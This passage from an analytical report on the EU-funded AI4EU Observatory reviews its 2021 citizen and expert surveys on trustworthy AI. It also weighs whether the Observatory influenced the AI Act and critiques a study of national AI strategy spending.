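Finally, the team tested statistically whether the answers grouped into awareness, attitude and trust. They did, but only 16 of the items were clear enough to keep. The three remaining trust items cover the EU, civil society groups and social media companies. Other researchers can reuse this part of PAICE to measure trust in institutions, but not trust in AI systems.

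### Differences between countries

Almost 80% of Romanians and Spaniards approved of AI, but fewer than half of the French did. Italians were also favourable, while Germans, the Dutch and Swedes were more sceptical. Poles had a positive attitude but relatively low trust. According to Barrué and colleagues, between 74% and 81% of people in Romania, Italy and Spain wanted to attend a free AI course, compared with less than half in Germany and the Netherlands.

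Scantamburlo and colleagues suggest that people in countries with less wealth and weaker digital skills may see AI as a way to catch up. The explanation fits the eight countries on wealth, but it conflicts with their own survey on skills, because Spaniards and Italians rated their digital skills highest and the French and Germans were among the least confident.

Some of the difference may come from the panel. Only 28% of Romanians had basic digital skills in 2021, so an online survey there probably missed much of the population, and the people it missed were likely to be less enthusiastic. The 2021 Eurobarometer supports this suspicion. Romania, the joint leader in PAICE, was the least optimistic country in the EU, with 49% expecting AI to have a positive effect over the next two decades. Expecting good effects differs from approving of AI, but the gap is too large to accept Romania's enthusiasm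 in PAICE without question.

### What the paper recommended

Scantamburlo and colleagues concluded that people approved of a technology they hardly knew, were out of touch with EU policy on it, and showed limited interest in learning more. To improve public information, they recommended more research on how the media cover AI, training for science and technology journalists, and reliable material in national languages. They also wanted the EU to check whether its channels for public participation worked, explain AI risks to groups such as children and older people, and hold more local events for people who take no part in the debate.

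On education, they recommended finding out who existing AI courses exclude, adding more humanities to computer science degrees, and changing the career incentives that discourage researchers from working across disciplines.

The advice on public information has the best support in the data, because few people had heard of the guidelines. The complaint about a lack of interest in education has weaker support, since 61% of respondents said they would like to attend a free course, although only half of those who rated their knowledge as low said so. The survey didn't ask about journalists, computer science degrees or research careers, so those proposals rest on the authors' wider views.

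### Two later studies of the same answers

Long Pham, AI4EU's community manager and a co-author of the survey, reused the data twice. *Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI* (Pham, O'Sullivan and Mai, 2023) compared "full" and "flawed" democracies, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification. Italy, Poland and Romania counted as flawed, and the other five countries as full. People in the flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI, averaging 3.85 out of 5 against 3.54, and more trust in institutions, at 3.82 against 3.64. Awareness of AI hardly differed between the two groups.

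According to the abstract, "Trust AI Solution" did not differ significantly, but the results table shows a small, significant difference (4.02 against 3.91). The name is also misleading, since the underlying questions were about the importance of laws, certificates and other safeguards.

The comparison is weak evidence about democracy because one group has only three countries, and anything else they share could explain the result. Spain was a full democracy with one of the highest approval rates. Pham and colleagues also applied the 2022 index to interviews from 2021, so a country near the boundary may be in the wrong group.

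The second study, *Addressing Digital and AI Skills Gaps in European Living Areas*, by Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues, compared places with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants with larger ones. People in smaller places rated their digital skills lower, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their AI skills, in their awareness of AI or in their attitude towards it. People in smaller places trusted institutions slightly less (3.68 against 3.74) and rated the safeguards slightly lower (3.91 against 3.98).

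Pham and colleagues read these gaps as greater scepticism in small communities, but a difference of 0.07 on a five-point scale has almost no practical meaning. Their call for digital training in smaller places is better supported because it rests on the gap in digital skills.

### How later surveys compare

PAICE took place 17 months before the release of ChatGPT, so almost no respondents could have used a chatbot like today's. They were judging AI by navigation apps, recommendations and what they had read or seen in films. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* later reported that 32.7% of Europeans had used generative AI in the previous three months. Use was low in Romania and Italy, two of the most enthusiastic countries in 2021, so approval did not lead to early adoption.

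Public demand for rules seems to have lasted. In a Eurobarometer survey from early 2026, 80% of respondents wanted AI development carefully regulated even if that constrained developers, while 15% preferred as few restrictions as possible (The Brussels Times, *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, 2026). This is better evidence of demand for rules than PAICE's 76%, because respondents had to weigh safety against developers' freedom. But the two surveys' questions are too different to show that support has grown.

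Privacy was still the leading concern in the European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), where 39% of respondents named it as a barrier to using AI and 36% named inaccurate information. PAICE had asked what organisations should prioritise, so the percentages are not comparable, but privacy came first in both surveys.

Attitudes to AI at work look more negative in newer surveys. CESSDA (2026), a consortium of European social science archives, described a survey of 11 countries from 2024 and 2025, which people could answer on paper or online. Around 40–55% accepted AI for administrative support or training, but there was strong opposition to using it for hiring decisions or monitoring employees. PAICE respondents also preferred AI that helps people to AI that evaluates them, though they were less opposed to hiring software. Only France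 and Poland were in both surveys, and the newer one did not include PAICE's reassuring description of the employer's system.

PAICE also had no question about job losses, which are now a major worry. Two thirds of Europeans think AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, according to Eurobarometer results summarised by data.europa.eu, though more than 70% say AI and robots improve productivity. The 63% approval rate from 2021 is therefore a poor guide to opinion today.

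### The expert consultation

The questionnaire for experts went online on 7 October 2021. *A questionnaire to consult European experts on Trustworthy AI* (Barrué, Cortés and colleagues, 2021) describes 42 planned questions on what trustworthy AI means, how to put it into practice and how to govern it. The team wanted answers from computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and political scientists, and shared the link through social media, the AI4EU platform and European AI networks. AI4EU (2021) was still appealing for respondents on 27 October, a few days before the deadline.

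Cortés and Scantamburlo report 254 respondents, of whom only about half finished. They wrote this while the survey was apparently still open, so the final number may be higher. Their preliminary results were:

- 56% were familiar with the trustworthy AI guidelines, and a fifth of these had used them.
- 52% said that stakeholders took little or no part in designing AI systems.
- 75% wanted more time and space for discussing responsible AI.
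- 57% had read at least part of the AI Act proposal or some commentary on it.
- About half supported the proposal's plan for a public EU database of high-risk AI systems, and 30% were undecided.
- 58% thought that soft law, meaning non-binding principles and codes, would contribute little or nothing to trustworthy AI.

Nobody can tell how well the respondents represent AI experts in Europe, because anyone with the link could take part. People who already cared about AI ethics were more likely to spend 20 minutes on the survey, so the share who had not read the guidelines was probably higher among AI developers in general than the 44% found here. The direction of the bias in the soft law result is hard to guess, since the survey could have attracted both supporters of strict regulation and company staff who preferred voluntary codes.

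The governance questions came near the end of the survey, so people who dropped out may not have reached them. Cortés and Scantamburlo do not say how many people answered each one. If only those who finished the survey answered them, the 58% amounts to about 74 people.

The report concludes that a significant part of the community had no strong position on whether to govern AI through regulation or soft law. This does not fit well with the 58% of respondents who were sceptical of soft law. The best published evidence of indecision is the 30% who were undecided about the database, which was only one measure in a long proposal. The questionnaire also included direct questions on whether people favoured regulating AI and whether they were satisfied with the Commission's proposal, but the report gives neither result.

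One possible explanation is that the 58% includes people without an opinion, since a chart caption places "I do not know" at the bottom of the scale for the soft law question. Even if it does not, doubting that voluntary codes work is different from supporting a particular law.

The team said it was analysing the answers for a scientific publication, but no such publication seems to have appeared. The missing results include how difficult experts found each of the seven requirements to implement and which assessment methods they considered useful. These results would have helped show whether the problems with ALTAI at de Volksbank were common elsewhere.

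## Did the Observatory influence EU AI policy?

There is no good evidence that the Observatory influenced EU AI policy. The clearest proof would be a citation in a document from the Commission, the European Parliament or the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. Other evidence would be a submission to a public consultation, if its ideas later appeared in a law, or a person who took ideas from the Observatory into a policymaking job. The Observatory had many links to EU policymakers, but ideas mostly went from them to the Observatory.

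A search for Commission and JRC documents citing the Observatory found none. The search did not cover Parliament documents or consultation responses, which may mention the Observatory, but Cortés and Scantamburlo do not report sending any responses. They mention the Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper, which set out options for regulating AI, only as background to their expert survey. They name the network of experts and the events as the Observatory's two significant outcomes, and claim no effect on policy. AI4EU claimed none in its CORDIS summary either. EU-funded projects have good reason to advertise any influence they have, so the omission is fairly good evidence that the Observatory had little.

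The team had chances to talk to people in policy. In March 2020 it helped organise a workshop in Barcelona on AI, human rights and the role of ombudsmen. It joined an EU–Canada roundtable on diversity in AI in April 2021, and its September 2021 workshop had a speaker from the AI committee of the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body. The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, advertised that workshop in *The Culture of Trustworthy AI*. Cortés and Scantamburlo do not mention a policy decision that followed from any of these events.

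### The timing of the AI Act

Most of the Observatory's main results came too late to affect the Commission's proposal:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The HLEG presents its trustworthy AI guidelines |
| June 2019 | The Observatory's first website is running |
| July 2020 | The HLEG presents ALTAI and its mandate ends |
| November 2020 | The Observatory's working groups begin |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
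| June 2021 | Citizen survey |
| October 2021 | Expert consultation |
| November 2021 | The Observatory's final report |
| December 2021 | AI4EU ends |
| December 2022 | EU governments agree their position on the Act |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| August 2023 | Full analysis of the citizen survey appears |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal |

The surveys and the final report could have affected only the negotiations after April 2021, which lasted more than two and a half years. But AI4EU ended before either governments or Parliament settled their positions, and the Observatory no longer had project funding to bring its results to negotiators. The full analysis of the citizen survey appeared two months after Parliament voted.

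The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Ideas that appear in both

The HLEG's guidelines clearly influenced the Act. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission explained that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from them. Parliament later wanted an article applying general principles to all AI systems, but the final text puts the HLEG's seven principles in recital 27 instead. Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not create duties of their own. Some of the principles, including human oversight, data governance and robustness, also have counterparts in the binding rules for high-risk systems. The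 Act leaves environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes.

None of this is evidence that the Observatory influenced EU AI policy. The guidelines were final before the Observatory's website existed, and its team took them as given. The Act resembles the Observatory's work because both started from those guidelines.

The team made one small contribution to the HLEG's work by taking part in the trial of the draft assessment list. Its comments may have improved a question in ALTAI, but there seems to be no public record of what the HLEG did with them. ALTAI is also voluntary, so even a suggestion that the HLEG adopted would not by itself have changed the law.

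The Commission proposed the public database of high-risk AI systems six months before the Observatory asked experts about it, which explains this overlap between the Observatory's work and EU policy. The experts' answers are evidence that the plan was popular, but they don't show where it came from.

AI literacy is a better candidate. The Commission's proposal had no article on it, and Parliament added one during the negotiations, after the citizen survey had shown how little many people felt they knew about AI. But the HLEG had already recommended courses to increase digital and AI literacy in June 2019, as Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés (2022) note in *Investing in AI for social good*. The Act's version is also narrower than what the Observatory's researchers wanted. It covers the staff of organisations that provide or use AI systems, while the researchers were mainly concerned with the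 general public.

### People with ties to policymakers

Several HLEG members worked with AI4EU. Virginia Dignum, whose group at Umeå shortened ALTAI for the open-call projects, served on the HLEG, according to the description of *Trustworthy AI* (2026), a textbook by Dignum, Aler Tubella and colleagues. Another member, the roboticist Raja Chatila, gave a keynote at the September 2021 workshop. OSAI's page on the platform, *The Observatory on Society and Artificial Intelligence*, lists both Dignum and Chatila in a team of nine, but the final report does not. Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, the HLEG's vice-chair, later co-wrote the two extra studies of the citizen survey.

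These links explain how the HLEG's ideas reached AI4EU so easily. They are much weaker evidence that AI4EU's ideas reached the HLEG, since the HLEG finished four months before the working groups started. Former HLEG members could still have told officials privately about the groups' results, but there is no record of this.

Three members of the working groups had direct experience of government work:

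- Risto Uuk had previously done research on trustworthy AI for the Commission.
- Manuela Battaglini, a digital ethics consultant and an author of the shuttle study, led a group on ethics for Spain's Charter of Digital Rights.
- Angeliki Dedopoulou of Huawei had advised the Commission's employment department for over five years through a consultancy, mainly on classifying skills and on digital credentials.

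Uuk and Dedopoulou had done this work before they joined, so it brought knowledge of the Commission into the groups. Battaglini's role is the more promising link because it overlapped with the Observatory's work. But according to her biography, the Spanish government chose her because of her own research. The government also presented the charter in July 2021, two months before the working groups presented their results. The charter is Spanish and non-binding, so influence on it would not be influence on EU law.

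After 2021, the members best placed to bring ideas into the negotiations were probably those whose employers lobbied on the Act, such as Uuk at the Future of Life Institute and the two people from Huawei. Even if one of their arguments had ended up in the law, it would be hard to separate the Observatory's influence from their employers' positions.

### The Commission had its own observatory

The Commission launched AI Watch in December 2018, a month before AI4EU began. The JRC runs it with the Commission's digital department, partly to monitor the EU's plan for coordinating national AI policies. *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) describes a steering group of member state representatives that met twice in 2019, guided the work and helped check information about national strategies.

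The Observatory had no comparable access to governments. Officials who wanted figures on AI investment or an overview of national policies could ask colleagues whose job was to provide them. On its website, AI Watch says of the JRC's work on the AI Act, "Our scientific input helped to make it possible". This is the JRC's own assessment, but in-house scientists who advise on a proposal at least have an obvious way to influence it.

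AI Watch also lists organisations and initiatives connected with its work, including the AI-on-demand platform, the OECD and Stanford University's AI Index. The list does not include the Observatory, though it has an entry for a German observatory on AI, work and society. Desruelle and colleagues do not mention AI4EU among the organisations AI Watch held early talks with in 2019, but they thank O'Sullivan for his help as an outside expert.

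The listing shows that AI Watch knew of the platform and thought it worth mentioning, but not that anyone there used the Observatory's work. The Observatory did use AI Watch's work when Foffano and colleagues relied on its inventory of national AI strategies to choose documents for their study.

### Do national AI strategies serve social good?

That study was the Observatory's most direct work on public policy. The Commission had encouraged every EU country to write an AI strategy and state how much it would invest. Foffano and colleagues wanted to know whether the countries' spending plans matched the EU's promises about AI for the good of society. An early version, Foffano's *European Strategy on AI* (2020), came out five months before the AI Act proposal.

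The study covered 15 national AI strategies that were official and available in English. They were collected between May and August 2020, when AI Watch counted 22 countries with at least a final draft. The documents ranged from 12 pages for Sweden to 154 for France.

Two researchers then separately looked for passages in which a country gave a specific sum for current or future spending. Each gave the passages descriptive labels, and the pair compared their results and agreed on a final set. They found 49 passages in 11 of the strategies:

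| Category | Passages |
|---|---|
| Education | 12 |
| General national funds | 11 |
| Private companies | 8 |
| Innovation | 7 |
| Public sector and research | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 |
| Society | 2 |
| International promotion | 1 |

The two passages under "society" were a Dutch plan to spend about €3 million on research into how digital technologies affect work, and a Danish fund for digital welfare services. Five strategies promised an ethics committee to supervise AI, but none gave a budget for it. Words such as "public", "society" and "education" were among the 30 most common in the documents. Foffano and colleagues concluded that there was a gap between words and actions, and that only education, among the EU's policy areas for social good, attracted significant investment.

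The finding about ethics committees is useful, because a committee without staff or money is unlikely to supervise much. The broader conclusions are less well supported. Denmark and the Netherlands account for 31 of the 49 passages, so the totals mostly show what two governments wrote down. A country may also have listed its spending in the national budget rather than in its strategy. Foffano and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not reflect actual investment.

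Counting passages also gives equal weight to very different sums. A Dutch research call worth €2.3 million and a French programme worth €15 billion each count once. The French money was for vocational training, mainly for low-skilled jobseekers and young people outside work and education, so most of it probably had little to do with AI. One Dutch entry under education was a scheme to attract trainees to farming, hospitality and recreation. The evidence that education was a major exception is therefore weak.

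Some of the entries were not commitments. The Belgian document said its plans would require at least €1 billion by 2030, which is a request for money, and the Finnish one said innovation funding "should" rise by €100 million. If anything, removing such entries would widen the gap between words and actions.

The paper recommends more money for teaching ethics and humanities in technical degrees, for improving the gender balance in computing, and for facilities where developers can test whether their systems comply with the law. It also recommends that EU countries share knowledge and tools so that some do not fall behind. Foffano and colleagues note that the Commission's revised 2021 plan already encouraged countries to adopt actions that had worked elsewhere, so this recommendation also overlaps with an earlier source.

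There is little sign that governments used the study, *Investing in AI for Social Good*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, has a page about it, which helped the study reach readers interested in AI ethics. Foffano and colleagues suggested a follow-up on whether countries had actually spent the money. This would have been more useful to policymakers than the original count, but the team does not seem to have published one.

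### What happened after 2021

Cortés and Scantamburlo say that the team's plan for keeping the Observatory going was in another deliverable, D5.5, "The AI4EU Observatory as a service". A search did not turn up this document, so it is unclear what the service would have offered, who would have paid for it, or whether anyone tried to set it up. By May 2022, when the national strategies study came out, Foffano was affiliated with the University of York.

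After AI4EU ended, several other EU-funded projects kept the platform running, and one called AI4Europe was due to take it over in July 2022. *Why and how to use the European AI-on-demand platform* (2022), a newsletter article from AI4Media, one of these projects, describes the Observatory as an example of "cross-project collaboration" but gives no details of new activities or editors. It does report that AI4Media had taken over AI4EU's online talks and renamed them AI Cafés.

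AI4Media also planned to add policy recommendations for the media sector to the platform's ethics section. This would have given the section a more direct role in policy, although the recommendations were to come from AI4Media's own research. The summary of AI4Media's final report on its contributions to the platform (AI4Media, 2024) lists software, AI models and the talks, but not policy recommendations or the Observatory.

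The Observatory's page was still online in December 2025. It offers "regular and accessible contributions" of four types: articles, reports, book reviews and pieces about art. The final report doesn't count the last two separately, so the description probably dates from early in the project. *Platform Elements*, an undated guide to the AI-on-demand platform's site, also mentions the page, along with ethics articles, reports, networks and an assessment tool.

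The ADR Association, a European association for AI, data and robotics, also reproduces the Observatory's introduction on its website, under the title *The Observatory on Society and Artificial Intelligence*. Visitors to such pages could easily conclude that the Observatory is still active.

One project continued for at least a year after AI4EU ended. The team had agreed with the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* to propose a collection of papers on the culture of trustworthy AI, the theme of the September 2021 workshop. The editorial board was still considering the proposal when the final report came out, but evidently approved it, because the University of Bologna's *Call for Papers* (2022) gives a deadline of 15 December 2022. The call was for research on public debate, education and practical learning, all described as directions suggested by the HLEG's guidelines.

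It is unclear whether the collection appeared as planned. Searches found no editorial introducing it and no article clearly labelled as part of it. But journals often publish papers for such collections one at a time, so some submissions may have come out as ordinary articles.
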